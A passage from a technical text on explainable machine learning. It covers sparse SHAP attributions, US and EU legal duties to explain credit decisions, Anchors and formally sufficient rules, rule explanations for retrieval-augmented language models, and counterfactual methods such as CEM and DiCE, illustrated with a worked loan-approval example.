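| Housing | 4 | +0.08 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

This list has only one more row than the top three, and it accounts for the whole −0.40. It also shows that income and work counted against the applicant, which the top three did not. But grouping loses detail. The applicant can't tell from "Debts" which debt to pay off, and opposite effects within a group cancel, as they do for housing. A bank could also hide an embarrassing feature by grouping it with favourable ones.

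Adding up contributions afterwards is also different from merging the features before the calculation, as in the earlier "acceptable track record" column. For applicant R, the contributions of the missed payment and the long account add up to +0.042, whereas the merged column contributed +0.063, and merging also changed the contribution of income. The results differ because the sum summarises the original list, while merging changes the calculation so that the bank always learns the payment record and the account's age at the same time.

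Another option is a sparse attribution, in which the explainer allows only a few contributions to differ from zero and recalculates them. The resulting short list can add up exactly and still mislead. Kernel SHAP's software can select a fixed number of features and refit the regression with only those, which must then account for the whole difference from the average. When all subsets are included, the least-squares solution divides the remainder equally among the selected features, whatever the model. If card debt, late payment and tenancy are kept, each receives a third of −0.26, or about −0.087, and their contributions become −0.207, −0.187 and −0.007.

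The new list adds up to −0.40 with no remainder, but the long tenancy, which had helped the applicant, now seems to have counted slightly against them. A sparse list is safer if it keeps the remainder as a separate entry. Alternatively, the bank could build a model that uses only a few features, provided that it predicts well enough, so that nothing would have to be cut from the list.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

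American lenders have had to give short lists of reasons for adverse credit decisions since long before SHAP. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing regulation require lenders either to disclose the principal reasons or to tell applicants that they have the right to ask for them. The official comment states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but it cites no evidence for this.

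The CFPB commentary, as it stood in August 2026, limits what a lender may leave out. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors that it scored, and the notice must include every factor that was a principal reason. A lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

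The commentary's two accepted methods of selecting reasons resemble SHAP. For a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP with independent filling subtracts the average points for each factor from the applicant's points for that factor. This matches one accepted method if the background data contain all applicants, and the other if they contain only applicants who just passed. In a model with interactions, however, a factor has no fixed number of points. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those two, but it does not explain how to judge similarity for such a model.

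A lender that wanted four reasons for the applicant with 20 features would leave out the favourable tenancy and list card debt, the late payment and two of the features with small contributions. If the small contributions are nearly equal, the last two reasons could change whenever the lender reran the explainer. The commentary sets no minimum size for a "principal" reason and does not require the notice to state how much of the shortfall the listed reasons explain.

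The applicant may also receive a second short list. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the ECOA.

Regulators' guidance on complex models has changed more than the rules themselves. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. In Circular 2023-03, it warned against relying uncritically on the sample forms. Its press release on lenders that use artificial intelligence said that a lender generally cannot point to "a broad bucket". For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because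 of spending behaviour would probably have to give more detail than that. The same objection would apply to a grouped explanation that gave only "debts" as a reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In a notice quoted in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, an article by the trade association America's Credit Unions, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it was not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the duty to give accurate, specific reasons applies to complex models, but it did not repeal the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

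### Explanations in European law

European Union law does not set a comparable number of reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

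The case of the €10 phone contract, C-203/22, concerned how much the agency behind the score had to explain. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcement decided the agency had done enough. The customer sued again, and the next court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert concluded that it had to disclose at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores produced with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that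 she could check the information.

The Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 entitles the person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court did not adopt the formula as the standard for a good explanation. A top-three list from a 20-feature model leaves 17 inputs unnamed, so on its own it would probably not satisfy the right to learn which personal data the company used. A bare list of 20 numbers might fail too, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court suggested describing how different data would have changed the result, which can be brief without relying on the largest contributions.

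According to the CJEU press release, a company cannot refuse to disclose information simply because its model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The court also said national laws cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers more lending decisions than the GDPR right does. The directive's right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data (Council of the European Union, 2023), so it also covers cases where a bank employee makes the final decision with the help of a score. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give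 the lender their own view and request a review. When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the applicant if the assessment used automated processing and how to contest the result. If the rejection was based on a credit database, the lender must also disclose the categories of data it considered.

The 2023 directive gave member states until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and required them to apply those laws from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Germany's new rules took effect on that date, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* by the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the next day that Spain had not yet approved its reform. A directive generally binds private lenders only through national law, so Spanish applicants may have to rely on the GDPR for now.

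The AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The phrase "main elements" allows a short explanation, but the article does not define how many elements are enough. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive for ordinary consumer loans.

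Article 86's starting date is less clear than the others. The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* makes the act generally applicable from 2 August 2026 and does not postpone Article 86. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 seems to apply already, but it depends on that classification, so applicants may be unable to use the right in practice before then. Some may have to wait longer, because the amending regulation on EUR-Lex generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

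## Anchors and other rule-based explanations

A top-k list can leave out features that decided the outcome. A rule-based explanation names a few feature values that are enough for the prediction, so the reader can ignore the rest. Applicant R's low income, for example, is enough for the refusal, whatever the payment record and the age of the account.

Anchors is the best-known method for finding such rules. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper illustrates the need for it with a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence that contained "not bad". The weight was accurate near that sentence, but a reader who applied it to a sentence with "not good" would expect the wrong result. The anchor for the original sentence is the pair "not" and "bad". A reader can expect a positive prediction for any new sentence that contains both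 words, and knows that the anchor doesn't apply if either is missing.

### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of conditions that the input x being explained satisfies. To test a rule, the explainer generates perturbed inputs z that also satisfy it. For tabular data, it takes a row from the background data and overwrites the features in the rule with x's values. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with words of the same part of speech, preferring those with similar meanings.

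Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as x, and coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A).

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and, if several rules reach it, prefer the one with the largest coverage. Without this preference, the explainer could list every feature value of x, which gives a very precise rule that applies to hardly anyone else. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), looked for the shortest precise rule instead. Short rules usually have wide coverage, but one condition on a rare value, such as an unusual occupation, can cover fewer people than two conditions on common values.

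The explainer can only estimate precision from a sample, so the formal requirement is

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ at 0.05, the method accepts a 5 percent risk that a rule is less precise than the threshold.

### The search

An input with 20 features has more than a million possible rules, so Anchors builds its rule step by step. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every case, and creates one candidate rule from each of x's feature values. It then keeps the most precise candidates and adds another condition to them in the next round.

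Most of the computation goes into finding the most precise candidates. Testing all of them equally often would waste model runs on obviously poor ones, so Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for choosing among options with unknown success rates. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step it tests one more perturbation for the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. Most samples therefore go to candidates that are hard to tell apart. Sampling stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the first's lower limit. The tolerance, 0.1 in the 2018 experiments, prevents endless sampling when two candidates are equally precise.

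The algorithm calculates its intervals from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. These intervals are narrow for estimates close to 1, which suits a search for precision above 0.95. In a simplified calculation with δ at 0.05, if every perturbation tested has the same prediction as x, 59 perturbations are enough to confirm a precision of 0.95. The Hoeffding bound, which the 2016 version used, would require 600.

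Anchors keeps several candidate rules after each round, a procedure known as beam search, because a search that kept only one could not undo a bad early choice. The word "not", for example, may add little precision until "bad" is added to the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten candidates. The search drops any candidate that covers no more cases than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage. When no candidates are left, it returns the anchor with the widest coverage. Generating an explanation took them between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) stores rules and adapts them to later inputs to save time.

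### The loan example

For applicant R, the first round of the search compares these rules:

| Rule for R | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.625 | 1 |
| Long account | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Low income | 1 | 0.5 |

The empty rule has a precision of 0.625 because the model refuses five of the eight possible combinations. Adding "long account" lowers the precision, since people with long accounts are more likely to get a loan. The rule "low income" passes the precision threshold and has a coverage of 0.5. Any longer rule would cover at most a quarter of applicants, so the search stops with "low income" as R's anchor.

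The approval of applicant P, who meets all three conditions, needs a longer rule:

| Rule for P | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.375 | 1 |
| No missed payment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long account | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sufficient income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No missed payment and long account | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sufficient income and no missed payment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sufficient income and long account | 1 | 0.25 |

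The last two rules are equally good, but the search returns only one of them, and small random differences in the estimated coverage can decide which. SHAP gave P's clean record and long account +0.083 each, but the anchor includes one and leaves out the other. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for the prediction, but they may not all be necessary. If P receives the rule "sufficient income and no missed payment", P might wrongly conclude that one missed payment would have led to a refusal, when the long account would have made up for it.

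The threshold also affects the anchor. At 0.7, P's anchor would be "sufficient income" alone, although the model refuses a quarter of the people that rule covers. At 0.6, the empty rule would be the anchor for R. An empty anchor means that the prediction hardly depends on the input. Empty anchors are typical when one outcome is much more common than the other, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software package that includes Anchors. If a bank refused 96 percent of all applicants, the empty rule would pass the usual threshold for every refusal, and no one would learn anything from it.

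### How well the rules predict new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations of some of a model's predictions help a reader predict others. They used three datasets: census records with people's incomes, records of people released from prison, and Lending Club loans. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. Simulated users then applied each explanation to cases they had not seen. A user given an anchor made a prediction only if the case satisfied the rule. A "naive" user given a LIME list added up the weights for every case, however different it was from the one the list explained.

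The researchers also simulated a user who relied on a LIME list only when it gave a probability above some cutoff. They chose the cutoff that made this user as precise as one with anchors, so they could compare the two users' coverage. The ranges below are percentages across the three models.

| Data | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
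| Income | 95.6–96.2 | 79.6–81.0 | 7.6–10.7 | 17.3–21.6 |
| Re-arrest | 93.4–95.8 | 65.7–76.6 | 1.1–6.8 | 1.5–17.3 |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7 | 77.0–80.2 | 16.6–28.6 | 5.4–12.2 |

The naive user is a weak baseline, since a local LIME list isn't meant to apply to everyone. Still, the comparison shows how much a reader can lose by not knowing where an explanation applies. Anchors had higher coverage in four of the nine combinations of data and model, and LIME in five. But the researchers used the test data to choose the LIME cutoffs, which ranged from 67 to 91 percent, so no real user could have set them this well. A separate study with 26 students tested whether people get similar benefits.

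The highest average coverage was below 29 percent, so one anchor leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained. For the boosted trees that predicted re-arrest, a random anchor covered 4.8 percent of cases on average, but ten anchors chosen to complement each other covered about half.

Anchors can also reveal faults in a model, which the reader can then check. One model that answered questions about photographs replied "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a picture of a dog. The anchor was the word "What", and the model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. In the re-arrest data, one anchor combined being male, black and unmarried with details of the person's criminal record, and the researchers concluded from this that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

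### Rules that are too long

Anchors for predictions near the model's decision boundary need many conditions. For one man in the census data, a model put the probability of earning more than $50,000 at 57 percent. His anchor had nine conditions, covering his age, sex, race, country, education, occupation, marital status, place in the household and capital losses, and leaving out only three of the model's features. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that the rule gave little insight beyond showing that almost any change would alter the prediction, and that LIME's list of feature contributions might be more useful in this case.

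Most anchors are much shorter. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) reported the lengths of 991 anchors for a model trained on a health survey. About 71 percent had a single condition and fewer than 6 percent had more than five, but the longest had 16. On data about employees leaving a company, the average length was 0.82, which means that many of the anchors must have been empty.

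*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared anchors with LIME and SHAP on two medical datasets with 13 and 16 features. It measured effective complexity, which estimates how many of an explanation's highly ranked features are needed to account for the prediction, rather than simply counting the entries in each explanation.

| Data | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
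| Heart disease | 3.5 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Thyroid cancer recurrence | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Each average covers 100 patients, who varied so much that the difference between anchors and LIME could easily be chance, though the difference between anchors and SHAP is too large for that. The study's satisfaction scores favoured SHAP, but a language model gave them, so they are weak evidence about what human readers prefer.

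### Conflicts, bins and unstable results

Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because both rules have to be precise. If both are at least 95 percent precise for the same population, the cases they share can amount to at most 5 percent of their combined coverage. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for such conflicts. They repeated the 2018 set-up with four types of model on each of the three datasets and used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy two anchors with different predictions.

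All 12 combinations contained conflicts. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, the share that conflicted ranged from 0.25 percent for a random forest on the re-arrest data to 9.38 percent for a logistic regression on the loan data. The longest anchor in each combination had between 12 and 17 conditions. However, the solver looked for any possible input that satisfied both rules, whether or not a real person had those values. The results show that a bank with a large collection of anchors will have contradictory ones, but not how often an actual applicant would fall under two that conflict.

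Another problem is that Anchors usually divides numerical features into bins, as LIME does, and one bin can contain incomes on both sides of the model's cutoff. Suppose the bank raises its income requirement to 42,000 while the upper bin still starts at 40,000, and a tenth of the people in that bin earn less than 42,000. For an approved applicant who earns 50,000, a rule with all three conditions has a precision of only 0.90, so no rule can reach the 0.95 threshold. In such cases Alibi returns a rule that falls short of it. For an applicant who earns 41,000 and meets both other conditions, the precision is only 0.10, because the model refuses this person but approves nine out of ten applicants who share all the same bins.

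Precision also depends on how the explainer generates perturbations. Sarpong and Commey point out that Anchors draws them in much the same way as LIME. Suppose 94 percent of applicants with a sufficient income have a clean payment record, compared with 6 percent of those with a low income, and account age is independent of both. If the explainer overwrites the income in randomly chosen rows, the rule "sufficient income" still has a precision of 0.75 for applicant P. But the model approves 97 percent of real applicants with a sufficient income, so this condition alone would qualify as an anchor if precision were measured on them.

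The two figures correspond to independent and conditional filling in SHAP, and the higher one is the better forecast for the next well-paid applicant. For texts, Alibi can replace words with a placeholder, with similar words, or with words that a language model suggests. For photographs, the 2018 method laid another picture over the patches outside the rule. The model still recognised a beagle underwater or with a human body, so it did not need the legs to identify the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that explanations from such unrealistic images do not allow comparisons between different photographs.

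The search is random, so repeating it can give a different rule. Amoukou and Brunel took 100 cases from each of three datasets and made 50 copies of each case, with changes too small to affect the prediction. Anchors gave an average of 10 different rules per case for criminal defendants, 7 for the health survey and 14 for the employees. For the defendants, it gave an average of 7 different rules even when the input stayed the same. Some of these rules may have been equally good, like the two for applicant P, but a person who received two of them would have no way to tell whether they were.

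A rule can include a feature that the model ignores. In one test from *A Sea of Words* (2022), the word "indie" appeared in four anchors for a text classifier that did not use it. An exhaustive search could not have produced this result, so shortcuts in the standard search are the likely cause.

### Rules that hold for every input

Some researchers want rules without exceptions. A sufficient set, in this strict sense, is a set S of features for which

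f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that has the same values as x on S.

The set is minimal if removing any feature would break this guarantee. Papers usually call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. Applicant R has one, consisting only of low income. Applicant P has two, which match the two anchors.

A simple procedure finds such a set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each one in turn. At each step, a logic solver checks whether any input with the same values for the remaining features gets a different prediction. The procedure removes the feature only if no such input exists.

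The result can depend on the order of the tests. For example, an applicant may meet none of the three conditions. If the procedure tests the low income first, it can drop that feature, because a missed payment and a new account are enough for a refusal. Neither of these can then be dropped, so the explanation has two features. If the procedure starts with the missed payment, it can drop both that and the new account, which leaves only the low income. Both sets are minimal, since no feature can be removed from either, but only the second is the smallest possible.

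The solver needs the model as a set of logical constraints, so this approach isn't model-agnostic. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) developed a way to translate boosted trees into such constraints. Their smallest example sorts animals into seven classes, with one single-question tree per class. For a bear, giving milk is enough for the prediction "mammal", because it gives that class a score of 0.3615 and no combination of the other features can raise another class above 0.2853.

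The anchor for a pit viper was the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The exact rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked anchors for larger boosted-tree models on five datasets. The table gives the share of anchors for which the solver found at least one exception, and the average number of conditions in each kind of rule.

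| Data (number of features) | Anchors with an exception | Anchor length | Minimal set | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (12) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending Club loans (9) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest (15) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Criminal defendants (11) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit (21) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) treats this kind of result as a serious objection to Anchors, because a solver should be able to confirm that a rule's features are sufficient if they are. But an anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions by definition, so finding one among all possible inputs does not contradict it. The table shows that a rule without exceptions would often be about twice as long as the anchor, and four times as long on the German credit data, so readers should take "almost always" literally.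 It does not show how common the exceptions are or whether they resemble real people.

Exact rules also take longer to compute when the model is complicated. On four of the datasets, turning an anchor into a minimal set took less than half a second on average. On the German credit data, it took about 8 seconds, and finding the smallest set took 63 seconds. Each check by the solver is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set is harder still because the solver must also rule out every smaller set.

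These explanations are long partly because the guarantee also covers inputs that could never occur. Siala and colleagues let the user exclude such inputs with background knowledge, for example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. The solver then ignores any exception that breaks such a constraint.

They also examined models that already consist of rules, which a bank might choose to avoid explanation methods altogether. If no two rules conflict and no condition is superfluous, the rule that applies to a case is itself a minimal sufficient set, and a person can read it directly. Many learned models don't meet these requirements. In the rule sets that the Orange software produced, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input.

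Decision trees cannot have such conflicts, but their paths may contain unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree for the loan model tests account age before income. The path for applicant R would then be "old account and low income", even though the account's age did not affect the refusal.

### Allowing some error

A compromise is to fix the exact values of a few features and require that the prediction stay the same with high probability, such as 0.9, instead of always. Amoukou and Brunel estimate this probability with a random forest. They also extend the fixed values to ranges, which gives a rule that looks like an anchor but is stricter. An anchor only has to be precise on average over the cases it covers, while their rule must reach the required probability at every point in its range. In the example of the raised income requirement, suppose just 4 percent of people in the upper bin earn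 less than 42,000. The rule "income above 40,000 and no missed payment" would have a precision of 0.96 and pass as an anchor, although the model refuses everyone between 40,000 and 42,000. Amoukou and Brunel's rule would have to start at 42,000.

On the three datasets from the stability test, the method's rules averaged 1.2 to 1.6 conditions and never exceeded nine. They covered slightly more cases than anchors and were at least as accurate. The altered copies of a case yielded only 1.1 to 1.5 different rules on average. The method is faster and more stable partly because it considers only the ten features that the forest uses most. It could therefore miss a rarely used feature that matters for one person.

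Since a case may have several sufficient sets, Amoukou and Brunel also report the share of them that include each feature. For applicant P, the income is in both sets and gets a value of 1, while the clean record and the long account are each in one set and get 0.5. These values resemble a list of contributions but have a simpler meaning than SHAP's, since a value of 1 means that every sufficient set includes the feature.

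*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) applies a similar relaxation to single decision trees. For most cases, its sets had around seven features and good precision. Anchors did worse on both size and precision, and its rules often included features that the tree had not tested on its path for that case.

### Rules from a local decision tree

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) fits a surrogate model, as LIME does, and derives a rule from it. According to *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), it generates cases close to the input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. It looks for neighbours on both sides of the decision, such as similar applicants who were approved and refused. LORE then fits a decision tree to the black box's predictions for these neighbours. The original input's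 path through the tree gives the rule, and other paths show which changes might lead to a different outcome.

The tree sets its own cut-off points, so LORE can find an income threshold of 42,000 without bins set in advance, as *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) notes. But the rule describes the tree, which may approximate the black box poorly. The rule can also contain unnecessary conditions, such as the long-account condition in R's path.

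### Rules for language models that use documents

In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) apply rules to language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The features are the documents, each either present or absent, and the user chooses which property of the answer to explain. A retention rule states that the answer always has this property when certain documents are present, regardless of which others are included. An omission rule states the same for when certain documents are absent.

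In one example, a medical chatbot receives five documents and wrongly plays down the benefits of rehabilitation for Long COVID. The search finds that the answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever the second and fourth documents are both present, but neither is enough on its own. A list with one score per document would not show that the error requires both.

The search runs in the opposite direction from Anchors, starting with all the documents and moving to smaller sets. If the model's answer lacks the property for some set of documents, no subset of it can be a retention rule, so the search skips them all. On questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question requires two documents, the search needed about 500 model calls to find all retention rules and about 250 for omission rules, compared with the 1,024 possible combinations of ten documents. With more than ten, a full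 search can become impractical. Rorseth and colleagues suggest testing documents in groups and splitting only the groups that matter. In a scenario with 50 documents containing malicious instructions, this method found a harmful pair in at most 78 calls.

These rules hold for every combination of documents, but they are based on one answer per combination, and a language model may answer differently the next time. They also apply only to the question the user asked. In the HotpotQA tests, the model sometimes guessed the right answer without the documents it was supposed to need. If it gives the right answer with every combination of documents, including none, the shortest retention rule is empty. An empty rule shows that the answer did not depend on the documents, whereas a score near zero for one passage could also mean that another passage supplied the same information.

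## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

An anchor gives facts that were enough for a decision, but people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concluded this from a survey of more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and the alternative they have in mind affects which ones.

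### Facts and foils

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil". In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain just as well.

A foil can also make a question easier to answer. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and the foil is a spider, the explanation only needs to say that the animal has six legs. That would not explain why the label is "beetle" rather than "fly", and an explanation with no foil would have to cover every feature that makes something a beetle.

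The loan model refuses applicant R, who could have several foils in mind. R might ask why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, why it refused R but approved P, or why it refused R this year after approving a loan last year. R and P differ in income and payment record, but only income explains the different decisions, since the model would still approve P if P had R's payment record. People often leave the foil unstated, so the explainer has to guess it. The guess is easy with only two outcomes, but a real applicant might be asking why the bank didn't offer a smaller loan or a lower interest rate.

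Miller warns against confusing foils with counterfactuals. A foil is a different outcome, such as approval, while a counterfactual describes different causes, such as a higher income. A counterfactual explanation is only one way to answer a question with a foil. For example, a SHAP list for R that uses an approved applicant as its reference case also explains why the model refused R and not the other applicant.

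Most of the research Miller reviewed concerns how people explain everyday events and behaviour to each other. This research gives designers a good reason to try contrastive explanations, but it does not show that they help people understand a credit model.

### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a target score y′, the explainer looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

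λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the model's score for x′ is from the target. The second is the distance between x′ and the original input, so it keeps the changes small. The explainer starts with a low λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

Suppose a model scores an applicant at 0.30, the target is 0.50, and each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.02. An income change of 10,000 counts as a distance of 1. With λ at 10, the best solution is to change nothing, which leaves the score at 0.30. With λ at 50, the solution is 7,500 more income and a score of 0.45, and with λ at 250 it is 9,500 more and a score of 0.49. The solution approaches the target from below and stops once it is close enough, because going further would only add distance. Such counterfactuals therefore lie next to the model's decision boundary, which makes them fragile when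 the model changes.

The distance measure d determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues tested three measures on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and their race. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. The table shows the answers for two white students with above-average predictions.

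| | First student: GPA | LSAT | Second student: GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.1 | 39.0 | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences | 1.5 | 38.4 | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.0 | 34.0 | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled | 3.1 | 34.0 | 3.7 | 32.4 |

GPAs vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so a large change in GPA looks small when differences are unscaled, which gives the second student a GPA below zero. Scaling each difference by how much the feature varies among students solves this. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure, which divides each absolute difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median, and adds up the results. Unlike squared differences, absolute differences tend to give sparse solutions, in which most features stay the same, and here only the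 LSAT score changes.

The scale used to compare changes in different features comes from the training data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two lenders with different training data. A year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on the other's. The lenders could give the same person different advice for this reason alone, and neither scale reflects how hard it would be for that person to earn more.

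### The loan example

R's score stays at 0 until the income reaches 40,000, so its slope gives a search no direction to follow. But with three yes-or-no conditions, the explainer can try every combination of changes. The table lists the sets of changes that reverse each decision, leaving out any set that contains a smaller one that also reverses it.

| Applicant | Current decision | Smallest changes that reverse it |
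|---|---|---|
| R: low income, missed payment, long account | refused | a sufficient income |
| P: meets all three conditions | approved | a low income; *or* a missed payment and a new account |
| Applicant who meets no condition | refused | a sufficient income and a clean record; *or* a sufficient income and a long account |

A higher income is enough to change the decision for R. Clearing the missed payment does not affect the decision, whether or not the income rises, even though the SHAP list and most of the LIME lists show the missed payment as a factor against the application.

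P's second counterfactual combines the missed payment and the new account because neither alone would lead to a refusal. Together, the two counterfactuals describe exactly what the approval depends on. If P received only the first, P might think that only income mattered.

### What must be present and what must be absent

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) present the contrastive explanations method (CEM), which explains a prediction by both the features that are present and those that are absent. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the prediction. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the prediction. Doctors often explain a diagnosis by what they did not find. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum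 or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

For a picture of a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of strokes that still looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. LIME highlights only parts already in the picture, so it could not highlight this line.

To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

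c × loss(δ) + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ × ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The loss falls as another class overtakes the original one, and stops falling once that class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms penalise the absolute and squared sizes of the additions, which keeps δ small and sparse. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress and rebuild typical inputs. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so this term steers the search towards realistic pictures. The search for a pertinent positive is similar, but it keeps part of the input and removes the rest.

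*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual. The original method differs mainly in allowing only additions. In the loan example, if we treat a feature as present when the applicant meets its condition, R's pertinent negative is a sufficient income, which matches the counterfactual. P already meets every condition, so P has no pertinent negative, although two counterfactuals exist.

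The method also needs a value that means "absent". For handwritten digits this can be the black background, but income has no obvious equivalent. The choice also affects pertinent positives, because the selected features only have to produce the prediction when all other features are set to their absent values. A minimal sufficient set gives a much stronger guarantee, since its features produce the prediction whatever values the others take.

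### Several alternatives at once

A single counterfactual may ask for something a person cannot do, even when an easier change would also work. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore proposed DiCE, which generates a set of k counterfactuals together. It minimises

average loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K).

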